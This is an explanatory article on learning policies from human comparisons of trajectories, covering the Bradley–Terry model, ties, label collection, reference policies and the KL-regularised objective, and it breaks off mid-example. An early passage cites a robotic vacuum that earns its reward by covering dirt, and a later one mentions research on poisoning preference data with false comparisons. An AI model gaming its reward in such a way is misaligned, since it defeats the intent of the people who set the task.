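# Learning a policy from human comparisons of trajectories

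## What it means to learn a policy from comparisons

Learning from human preferences is a family of machine-learning methods in which people teach a system by comparing examples of its behaviour. A person sees two things the system might do, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers to one question, and picks the better one. An algorithm then uses many of these choices to make the system more likely to behave in the ways people preferred. Researchers developed the methods on robots and video games, and companies now use them to train the large language models behind chatbots.

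The methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a numerical signal of success. An engineer usually writes a formula for that signal, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg, where the formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) points out that a robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt can earn the reward by covering the dirt up. Where the formula fails, people have to convey what they want in some other form.

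### Why ask people to compare

People could demonstrate a task for the system to imitate, but then somebody has to be able to do it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Few people could steer the robot's joints through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like one. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the person giving feedback to a sports coach, who improves athletes without being able to match them. Even when people can demonstrate a task, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system learning from them struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine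 to do.

People could also give each behaviour a score. However, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that even after careful training, raters differ substantially in how they use a scale, and a single rater may use it differently on another day. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use a scale. Christiano and colleagues said they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent in them than in absolute scores.

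The best direct test is an older one, reported in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on a website for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned each person either to put a number on every item or to say which of two items had the larger number, then turned the numbers into comparisons by ordering them. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. The gap was large for distances between cities (17% against 46%) but tiny for the quality of advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where there is no right answer and "error" meant disagreement between people. Comparing was also quicker in every task. These results are possible because people don't compare two things by privately scoring each and subtracting. If they did, their scores would contain at least as much information as their comparisons,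 since anyone with the scores could work out the order.

A comparison carries less information than a score, since it gives one bit while a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues found that with $n$ judgements spread evenly over $d$ items, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ whether people compare items or score them. More data therefore doesn't favour either method, and comparing is more accurate only if its noise is low enough to make up for the lost information.

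Comparisons are also not always easier to give than ratings. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and on one simulated robot a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips looked alike. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, suggest using ratings, which take less effort, to find the good items and comparisons to put those items in order.

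People also contradict their own comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, which is the pattern one would expect, though the sample is small. How the question is asked matters too. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, sometimes one at a time and sometimes side by side, and the resulting orderings disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Comparisons do remove each rater's private scale and require no skill at the task itself, but the claim that they are easier is too broad.

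### The objects

The standard model of step-by-step behaviour is the Markov decision process. At step $t$ the system is in a *state* $s_t$ and takes an *action* $a_t$. It then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The first state comes from a fixed distribution $\rho$.

A *trajectory* is the full record of one course of behaviour:

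$$\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_H).$$

A short stretch of it is a *segment*. Labellers in robotics usually see segments, because nobody wants to watch the whole thing.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Together with the environment, it fixes how likely every trajectory is:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

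Only the $\pi$ factors are open to training. The rest belongs to the world.

A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward of a whole trajectory is the sum

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$. In learning from comparisons nobody observes $r$. An algorithm may infer a reward from people's choices, or do without one.

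The last object measures how far one policy has moved from another. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) of $\pi$ from $\mu$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_s\rho(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on actions that are rare under $\mu$. Swapping $\pi$ and $\mu$ generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

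### The setup: a dataset, a reference policy and a learner

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, put the whole problem into two expressions. (Their own subject is what an attacker can do by planting false comparisons, but the setup is general.) The preference dataset is

$$D=\{(\tau,\tau',o)\},$$

where $o=1$ means that the labeller preferred $\tau$ and $o=-1$ means that the labeller preferred $\tau'$. There is also a reference policy $\mu$, typically a model that has already had some training. A learner $L$ takes both and returns a new policy:

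$$\pi=L(D,\mu).$$

The smallest useful case has one state, such as the question "Why does ice float?", and three actions, each a complete answer.

| Answer | What it amounts to | Probability under $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and short: water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense | 0.2 |
| B | Correct, after a long detour | 0.3 |
| C | Short, confident and false: ice floats because it is cold | 0.5 |

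A labeller compares answer A with answer B and prefers A, then compares answer C with B and prefers B. Nobody compares A with C. The dataset is $D=\{(\tau_A,\tau_B,1),(\tau_C,\tau_B,-1)\}$, where $\tau_A$, $\tau_B$ and $\tau_C$ are the question followed by answers A, B and C respectively.

Any procedure that turns $D$ and $\mu$ into a policy counts as a learner, including one that ignores the data and returns $\mu$. Learners that use the comparisons differ in what they fit to them. Some, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), fit the policy directly. Others, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as Nika and colleagues define it, estimate a reward and then search for a policy with high estimated reward. Wirth and colleagues also describe learners that fit a model of which trajectory in a pair the person would choose, and derive a policy from that model.

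Counting the comparisons that a new policy respects, meaning those where it makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the other, is a poor way to judge a learner. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 respects both records in $D$, but it still gives a false answer about a third of the time. A policy that always answers A respects only one record, because B and C are tied at zero. Yet anyone who believed the labels would choose the second policy. Wirth and colleagues note that in general the difference in probability between the two trajectories "can be infinitesimal", and they aim instead for policies that produce trajectories no other trajectory beats. They add that real comparisons can contradict each other, in which case no policy satisfies them all and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. The methods they surveyed gave every comparison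 the same weight.

A better measure is the policy's expected reward, under whatever reward the labels are based on. Suppose the three answers are really worth 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy then earns $0.2\times2+0.3\times1+0.5\times0=0.7$ on average. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would earn 1.3, and one that always answered A would earn the maximum of 2. In practice nobody knows these values, so researchers often test learners on tasks with a known reward, which they hide from the learner and use to generate the labels. Christiano and colleagues did this alongside their experiments with people. For behaviour with no known reward, such as the backflip, they could only have people judge the result. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, compared the learned policy's value with that of an expert's policy.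 Both groups also wanted to ask as few questions as possible, since each one takes up a person's time.

A policy's distance from $\mu$ also matters. With natural logarithms, the policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a KL divergence of about 0.27 from the reference policy, and the policy that always answers A has one of about 1.61. The second policy gets more reward if the labels are right, but it depends entirely on two judgements by one person, and people often reverse their judgements. The policy a learner returns is usually called the *aligned policy*, whether or not people will want it.

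### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, show how this fits the definitions above. The prompt is the first state, and each new token is an action. The next state is the old text with the token appended. For example, if the prompt is "Why does ice float?" and the first token is "Water", the next state is "Why does ice float? Water". The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The trajectory is the prompt together with the finished response.

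Nothing in the environment is random, because appending a token always has the same result. Every $P$ factor in the trajectory formula is therefore 1, and the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is just the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A special end-of-sequence token closes the response. In the version set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), every token earns zero reward until that last one, which collects the reward for the whole response.

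A second description of the same model treats the complete response as one action. *CPGD* (2025) calls the two descriptions the *token-level* and the *response-level* decision process. At the response level, a single exchange has one state, one action and no transitions. This is a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which an action has no effect on later states. Nika and colleagues treat it as a special case of their setup and define DPO only for that case.

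Any given response has the same probability under both descriptions, so the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience. The response level fits how the labeller judged whole answers. The computer generates one token at a time, as in the token-level description, which also keeps the set of actions manageable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible actions at each step, but about $10^{94}$ possible responses of twenty tokens, too many for any learner to list. The ice example works at the response level and is simplified to only three possible responses. A real model spreads its probability over so many responses that any particular long one is very unlikely.

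Comparisons of language model responses are easier to interpret than comparisons of robot clips in one respect, because both responses normally answer the same prompt. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the robot clips generally began from different states, so one clip might look better only because it had a more favorable starting state.

### Where the method came from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned paired comparison into a method of measurement in 1927, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model of how people choose that most learners now assume. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups, led by Akrour and by Cheng, who introduced it independently in 2011. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a formal framework. In the same year, Wilson and colleagues used a dataset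 of triples, each made up of two trajectories and a response, which is $D$ in different notation. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks represent the policy and the reward. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. The name RLHF came later than the method, and Christiano and colleagues, whom people often cite as the founders of RLHF, called their own work preference-based reinforcement learning.

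## The comparison dataset and the meaning of a label

Each record in a preference dataset is one person's choice between two trajectories. Learning a reward or a policy from these choices requires a model of how people choose, and nearly all methods use the Bradley–Terry model. The meaning of a label depends on both this model and how the labels were collected.

### What one record holds

The record $(\tau,\tau',o)$ lists its trajectories in some order, often the order in which the labeller saw them. Most learners ignore the order and treat $(\tau_A,\tau_B,1)$ and $(\tau_B,\tau_A,-1)$ as the same record. This is fine unless labellers tend to pick whichever trajectory comes first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a correction, proposed by Davidson and Beaver in 1977, that multiplies the merit of the first item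 by a constant factor.

Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal starting states by assuming they could reset the system to any state. Christiano and colleagues couldn't do that, so their labels partly reflect where each clip began.

The labellers watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that labellers couldn't compare and stored every other label as two weights that sum to 1. A preference put all the weight on one clip, and a tie put half on each.

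A tie is evidence that two trajectories are about equally good. A "cannot compare" label is harder to interpret. One of the clips may have been confusing, in which case leaving out the pair loses nothing. But the labeller may have seen two clips that were good in different ways and had no way to weigh one against the other. Leaving out those pairs removes the cases where scoring each trajectory with a single number works worst.

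Ties are common, especially when the two sides are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) counted them on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two chatbots. Ties made up 11.4% of the votes for the median pair of chatbots and 21.1% among pairs where neither chatbot had a clear lead.

Researchers drop ties, label them half and half, or turn each one into two records with opposite labels, as *EditReward* (2025) does for edited images. Under the usual training loss, the two opposite records have the same effect as one half-and-half label that counts double. *RENEW* (2026) tried both dropping ties and labeling them half and half in three puzzle environments and found small differences that didn't consistently favor either method, so the choice between them may not matter much.

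Forcing a winner does more harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores to make a tied pair. In the tied pair, they labelled the marginally better translation the winner. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data made the translations worse, though it kept the policy closer to $\mu$. Developers of large models tend to avoid such pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses, and the Qwen2 team sampled several responses and kept only the best and the worst.

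On some labelling forms, annotators also rate how much better the preferred answer is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records this rating as a whole number from 1 upwards and converts it into a margin. By default the margins are equally spaced, so the step from level 1 to level 2 counts as much as the step from 2 to 3. Equal spacing is convenient, but annotators have no particular reason to use the levels that way. *ResponseRank* (2025) also tried two indirect signs of preference strength: how quickly a person answered and how much four annotators agreed. It suggests that response time may have been a poor guide in its dataset because the annotators were filling in other fields at the same time.

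### Where the pairs come from

The simplest way to get a pair is to sample two responses from $\mu$. In the ice example, $\mu$ gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Two independent samples are the same answer 38% of the time, B and C 30%, A and C 20%, and A and B 12%. The best answer, A, gets the fewest comparisons because the model writes it least often. Pairs can also come from other models, from earlier versions of the same model, or from responses that people wrote or selected.

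The number of labels per pair also matters. A single label for A over B barely distinguishes a pair where 80% of people prefer A from one where 99% do, while a hundred labels would distinguish them easily. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one dataset with four annotators per pair, so the measured share preferring A can only be a multiple of 25%. It notes that another dataset has a single labeller for most comparisons.

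Since labels cost money, researchers have tried to choose the most informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and had people label those for which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because they are the most ambiguous. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) got its best datasets by pairing strong responses with clearly weaker ones, and found that several established methods did worse than random choice, often because they compared two strong responses.

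Whether to compare close answers or clearly different ones depends on the purpose. If people choose A over B with probability $p$, one label carries information proportional to $p(1-p)$ about the size of the gap between them. This product is 0.25 for equal answers and about 0.10 when one answer wins 88% of the time, so close pairs are better for measuring gaps. They are much worse for establishing which answer is better. At a win rate of 52.5%, it takes roughly a thousand labels before the majority is right 95% of the time, while at 88% it takes three. A learner also gains little from knowing which of two nearly equal answers is better.

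Clear gaps in quality between responses are also useful only up to a point. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) varied the quality of the losing responses in simulations. When nearly all the losing responses were very bad, or nearly all were very good, the comparisons linked the responses to each other poorly and the learned reward was less accurate.

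*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that one scheme for selecting pairs worked best when labels were almost unlimited and another when they were scarce. Any scheme that uses earlier labels to pick the next pair makes the records depend on each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this dependence makes it harder to estimate how uncertain the learned reward is.

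### From rewards to choices

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ as

$$P(o=1\mid\tau,\tau')=\sigma\big(R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. As the gap grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

With the rewards from the ice example, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the model gives these win probabilities:

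| Comparison | Difference in reward | Probability that the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.731 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.731 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.881 |

Under this model, even the false answer C beats the best answer in about one comparison in eight, so a "wrong" label is ordinary noise.

A learner has to go the other way, from labels to rewards. Because $1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$, one expression covers both possible labels:

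$$P(o\mid\tau,\tau')=\sigma\big(o\,[R(\tau)-R(\tau')]\big).$$

If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Its logarithm is the *log-likelihood*

$$\ell(R)=\sum_{(\tau,\tau',o)\in D}\log\sigma\big(o\,[R(\tau)-R(\tau')]\big),$$

and the maximum-likelihood fit is the reward that makes this sum as large as possible. When several labels cover the same pair, they can go into one term. Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, and $y_{ij}$ the number that $i$ won. Then

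$$\ell(R)=\sum_{i<j}\Big[y_{ij}\log\sigma(R_i-R_j)+(m_{ij}-y_{ij})\log\sigma(R_j-R_i)\Big].$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so differentiating with respect to $R_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial R_i}=\sum_j\big[y_{ij}-m_{ij}\,\sigma(R_i-R_j)\big].$$

At the best fit, each answer's expected number of wins equals the number it actually got. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that one can also derive the model from this condition, by looking for the probabilities that satisfy it while assuming as little else as possible.

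Now suppose that people compare each pair of answers 100 times. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times and A beats C 88 times. That makes 161 wins for A, 100 for B and 39 for C. Set C's reward to 0. The condition for B is

$$100\,[\sigma(R_B-R_A)+\sigma(R_B-R_C)]=100,$$

which holds only if A is as far above B as B is above C. Call that gap $d$. The condition for A becomes

$$100\,[\sigma(d)+\sigma(2d)]=161,$$

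and its solution is $d\approx0.995$. The fitted rewards are therefore 1.99, 0.995 and 0. They miss 2, 1 and 0 slightly because the expected counts were 73.1 and 88.1 and people can't cast a tenth of a vote.

With real labels, chance causes far more error than rounding. The 100 direct comparisons of A and C estimate the gap between them with a standard error of about 0.31. The comparisons that go through B give an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.32, and combining the two reduces the standard error to 0.22. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical circuit. Each compared pair is a wire that conducts better the more labels it has, and the error in a fitted gap depends on the resistance between the two items. Comparing A with B and B with C therefore helps to rank A against C, even if nobody compares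 A and C directly.

### Logistic regression on differences

Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$\log\frac{P(\tau\text{ wins})}{P(\tau'\text{ wins})}=R(\tau)-R(\tau').$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For the three answers, each comparison becomes a row with $+1$ in the column of one answer, $-1$ in the column of the other and 0 in the third. The fitted coefficients are the rewards. The regression has no constant term, and adding one would give the first item the bonus that Davidson and Beaver proposed.

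A model that gives every answer its own coefficient can't score an answer that nobody has compared, so learners usually compute the reward from features of the trajectory. If $R(\tau)=\omega\cdot\phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of features and $\omega$ a list of weights, each row holds the difference $\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')$ and the regression estimates $\omega$. Nika and colleagues analyse this version. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but the loss is still $-\log\sigma$ of the difference between two outputs.

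If no set of rewards matches people's choices, the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair appears in the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood minimises the average KL divergence between the real choice probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, the fitted reward gap between A and B is 0.68. If people instead compare A with C 1,000 times, and all three win rates stay at 73%, the gap between A and B falls to 0.52.

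### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that each trajectory has one value, which is the same for every labeller and doesn't depend on the trajectory it is compared with. This excludes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and labellers who want different things.

It also assumes that only the difference between two values matters. Two excellent answers one unit apart should split the votes the same way as two terrible answers one unit apart. Odds also multiply, so if A beats B with odds of 2.72 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 7.39 to 1. The 300 labels above fit this rule almost perfectly, since $(73/27)^2$ is 7.31 and $88/12$ is 7.33. A dataset with only two of the three pairs can't be checked this way, because some set of rewards always fits.

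The assumption about differences also means that the reward gap measures how reliably people choose one trajectory over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If one answer is a copy of another with a single typo corrected, almost everyone would pick the corrected copy and almost nobody would think it much better, yet the model assigns the pair a very large gap because the choice is nearly unanimous. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently, one from a pool of winners and one from a pool of losers. Making the winner by editing the loser, as in the typo example, breaks that independence, and they give it as a case where the model may not fit.

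Finally, the model assumes a particular kind of noise. A labeller is taken to perceive each trajectory's value with a random error and pick the one that seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, their difference follows the logistic distribution and the choice probability is exactly $\sigma$. With Gaussian errors the result is Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit about equally well in practice. In the running example, their predictions are too close for a hundred labels to separate. If both give A a 73.1% chance against B, and B the same chance against C, Thurstone's model gives A 89.1% against C and Bradley–Terry gives 88.1%.

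For large gaps the shape matters more. At a gap of 5, Bradley–Terry has the worse trajectory winning about once in 150 comparisons, and the matching Gaussian model about once in 970. Christiano and colleagues thought that even the larger figure was too small, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. They assumed that a labeller picks at random 10% of the time:

$$P(o=1\mid\tau,\tau')=0.9\,\sigma\big(R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big)+0.05.$$

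Half of the random picks are right by luck, so the worse trajectory wins at least 5% of the time, however large the gap.

Including an error rate in the model limits how much a single mistaken label can distort the fitted reward. When a label contradicts a reward gap of 10, the plain model adds a loss of about 10. With a 10% error rate, no label can add more than about 3. However, the fitted rewards then depend on the error rate the researchers assumed. If A beats C 88 times in 100, the gap is 1.99 under the plain model and 2.47 with a 10% error rate.

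### Making room for ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no probability left over for a tie. Two extensions provide one. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a labeller can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold $\alpha$. Writing $\Delta$ for $R(\tau)-R(\tau')$, they get

$$P(\tau\text{ wins})=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(\tau'\text{ wins})=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha),$$

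and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted the odds between the two winners to stay as they were. He made the three outcomes proportional to

$$e^{R(\tau)},\qquad e^{R(\tau')}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\nu\,e^{(R(\tau)+R(\tau'))/2},$$

where the last term is for a tie and $\nu$ sets how common ties are.

Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha=\log 3$ and $\nu=1$, so that equally good items tie half the time. With those settings, A against B comes out as follows:

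| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Wins for A per win for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | none | 0.269 | 2.72 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.35 |
| Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.72 |

The last column shows the gap a researcher gets by dropping the ties and fitting Bradley–Terry to the remaining comparisons. If people behave as Davidson supposed, the fitted gap is still 1. If they behave as Rao and Kupper supposed, it rises to 1.47, because ties removed a larger share of B's wins than of A's. Counting half the ties as wins for A and half as wins for B makes the gap too small, at 0.77 under Rao–Kupper and 0.5 under Davidson. Whether dropping ties is safe depends on why people declare them. When Chen and colleagues built the two extensions into DPO and labelled the tied pairs as ties, adding those pairs no longer made the results worse.

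### What the labels leave open

Some features of the reward stay unknown however many labels people provide. If both responses in every comparison answer the same prompt, adding a constant to all the rewards for that prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the labels exactly as well as 102, 101 and 100. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't mean that the first response is better. Comparing clips that start from different states limits how far the rewards for one state can shift relative to those for the other. Adding the same constant to all the rewards still doesn't affect the labels, and Christiano and colleagues removed this constant by normalizing the learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

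The same thing happens within a prompt if no comparisons link some answers to the rest. Suppose people compare two further answers, D and E, only with each other. The labels can show that D is better than E, but not whether either is better than A. One comparison of D with A or B would connect the groups, but a single label would give only a rough estimate of their relative position.

The unit of reward is also a convention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) writes the choice probability as $\sigma(\theta\,[R(\tau)-R(\tau')])$, where $\theta$ is lower for less careful annotators. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with $\theta=0.5$ give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $\theta=1$, so careless labelling has the same effect on these probabilities as a smaller difference in quality. The usual fit sets $\theta=1$ for everyone. *MixDPO* (2026)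 objects that fixed settings of this kind treat every label as equally decisive.

The unit doesn't matter for picking the best of several answers, which requires only their order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes training an ordinary classifier to recover that order. But a learner that weighs reward against distance from $\mu$ also needs the sizes of the differences in reward.

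Unanimous labels cause a different problem. If A and B are the only answers and A wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the fitted gap is infinite. In 1957 Ford worked out the general condition for a finite fit. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, then, as Han and colleagues explain, a unique finite fit exists only when a path of arrows leads from every answer to every other. The fit can therefore still be finite when the labels for one pair are unanimous. If A beat C in all 100 comparisons but the other counts stayed the same, C would still have some wins over B, and B over A, and the fitted gap between A and C would be 2.69.

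The two-label dataset from the start of the ice example fails Ford's test, since A beat B, B beat C and nothing beat A. Many language-model datasets also fail it, because they have one pair of responses per prompt and one label per pair. The labels alone don't give a finite fit for such data. A network that scores all prompts with the same parameters helps, because evidence from one prompt then affects the rewards on others. Nika and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, which keeps the fit finite. If each of the three answers has its own weight, the same two labels give a gap between A and B of 1.63 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 3.36 with $\lambda=0.01$.

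## The reference policy

A preference dataset doesn't determine a policy, because it ranks only some answers to some prompts, and a policy must assign a probability to every possible answer to every prompt. Even if we knew the rewards exactly, choosing those probabilities to maximize expected reward wouldn't give a useful policy. In the ice example, the resulting policy would give answer A every time, in the same words.

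Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A better reward doesn't fix it, because even if the top-scoring text is the best one, nobody wants a language model that can write only that text. They accept that one good output may be enough in translation or summarisation, but a spread of answers also shows how uncertain the model is. The reference policy $\mu$ prevents the collapse by giving the learner a full set of probabilities to adjust.

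### Four jobs for one model

Developers usually begin by training a language model to imitate good example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model then serves as the reference policy $\mu$. Training of the new policy can start from this model's parameters, and the training objective can penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The model can also generate the answers that people compare, and its probabilities can act as a prior belief about which answers are reasonable.

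Where possible, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023) used the same model to generate the answer pairs, start training and serve as the reference policy $\mu$. In one public dataset of 170,000 dialogues, an unknown model had written the answers, so they fine-tuned another model on the preferred answers as a substitute. This at least made those answers likely under $\mu$.

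Using an anchor that differs from the source of the pairs can cause problems. In the ice example, suppose the anchor gives the false answer C 60% of the time, but the compared answers came from a model that never wrote C. None of the labeled pairs include C, so the learned reward for C is a guess, and most of the policy's output depends on that guess.

An anchor that differs from the starting point causes another problem, because the penalty pulls the policy towards a different model's behaviour from the first step. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 with DPO, using a stronger but unrelated model as the anchor. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The score fell from 8.5 before training to 7.85 at best, and with a weak penalty the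 model broke down.

$\mu$ is least suited to serving as a prior belief about *good* behaviour. A language model's probabilities largely reflect what people write. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be able to recognise but shouldn't assert in half of its answers. One of the models that Liu and colleagues started from gave the better answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of test pairs. Length may explain part of this, since long answers have low probabilities whatever their quality. Still, $\mu$ is a much better guide to whether text is coherent than to which of two coherent answers is right.

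### The objective and its solution

The standard objective rewards good answers and charges for distance from $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

The solution has a simple formula. For a single prompt, leaving out $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$F(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, taking out a factor of $-\beta$ puts both sums under one logarithm:

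$$F(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing by its total gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator leaves

$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each answer a probability proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

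The derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may only approximate $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories. For trajectories, the formula also requires a deterministic environment, as in text generation, because a policy can't make favorable random transitions more likely.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula from the reverse problem, which is to find the policy closest to $\mu$ among those whose expected reward is at least some fixed level. It adds that the objective does not require variety. The policy can still concentrate on a few high-reward answers if $\beta$ is small.

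### What β does

Suppose the reference policy is weaker than the earlier one, with probabilities 0.6 for C, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for A. The rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the new policy.

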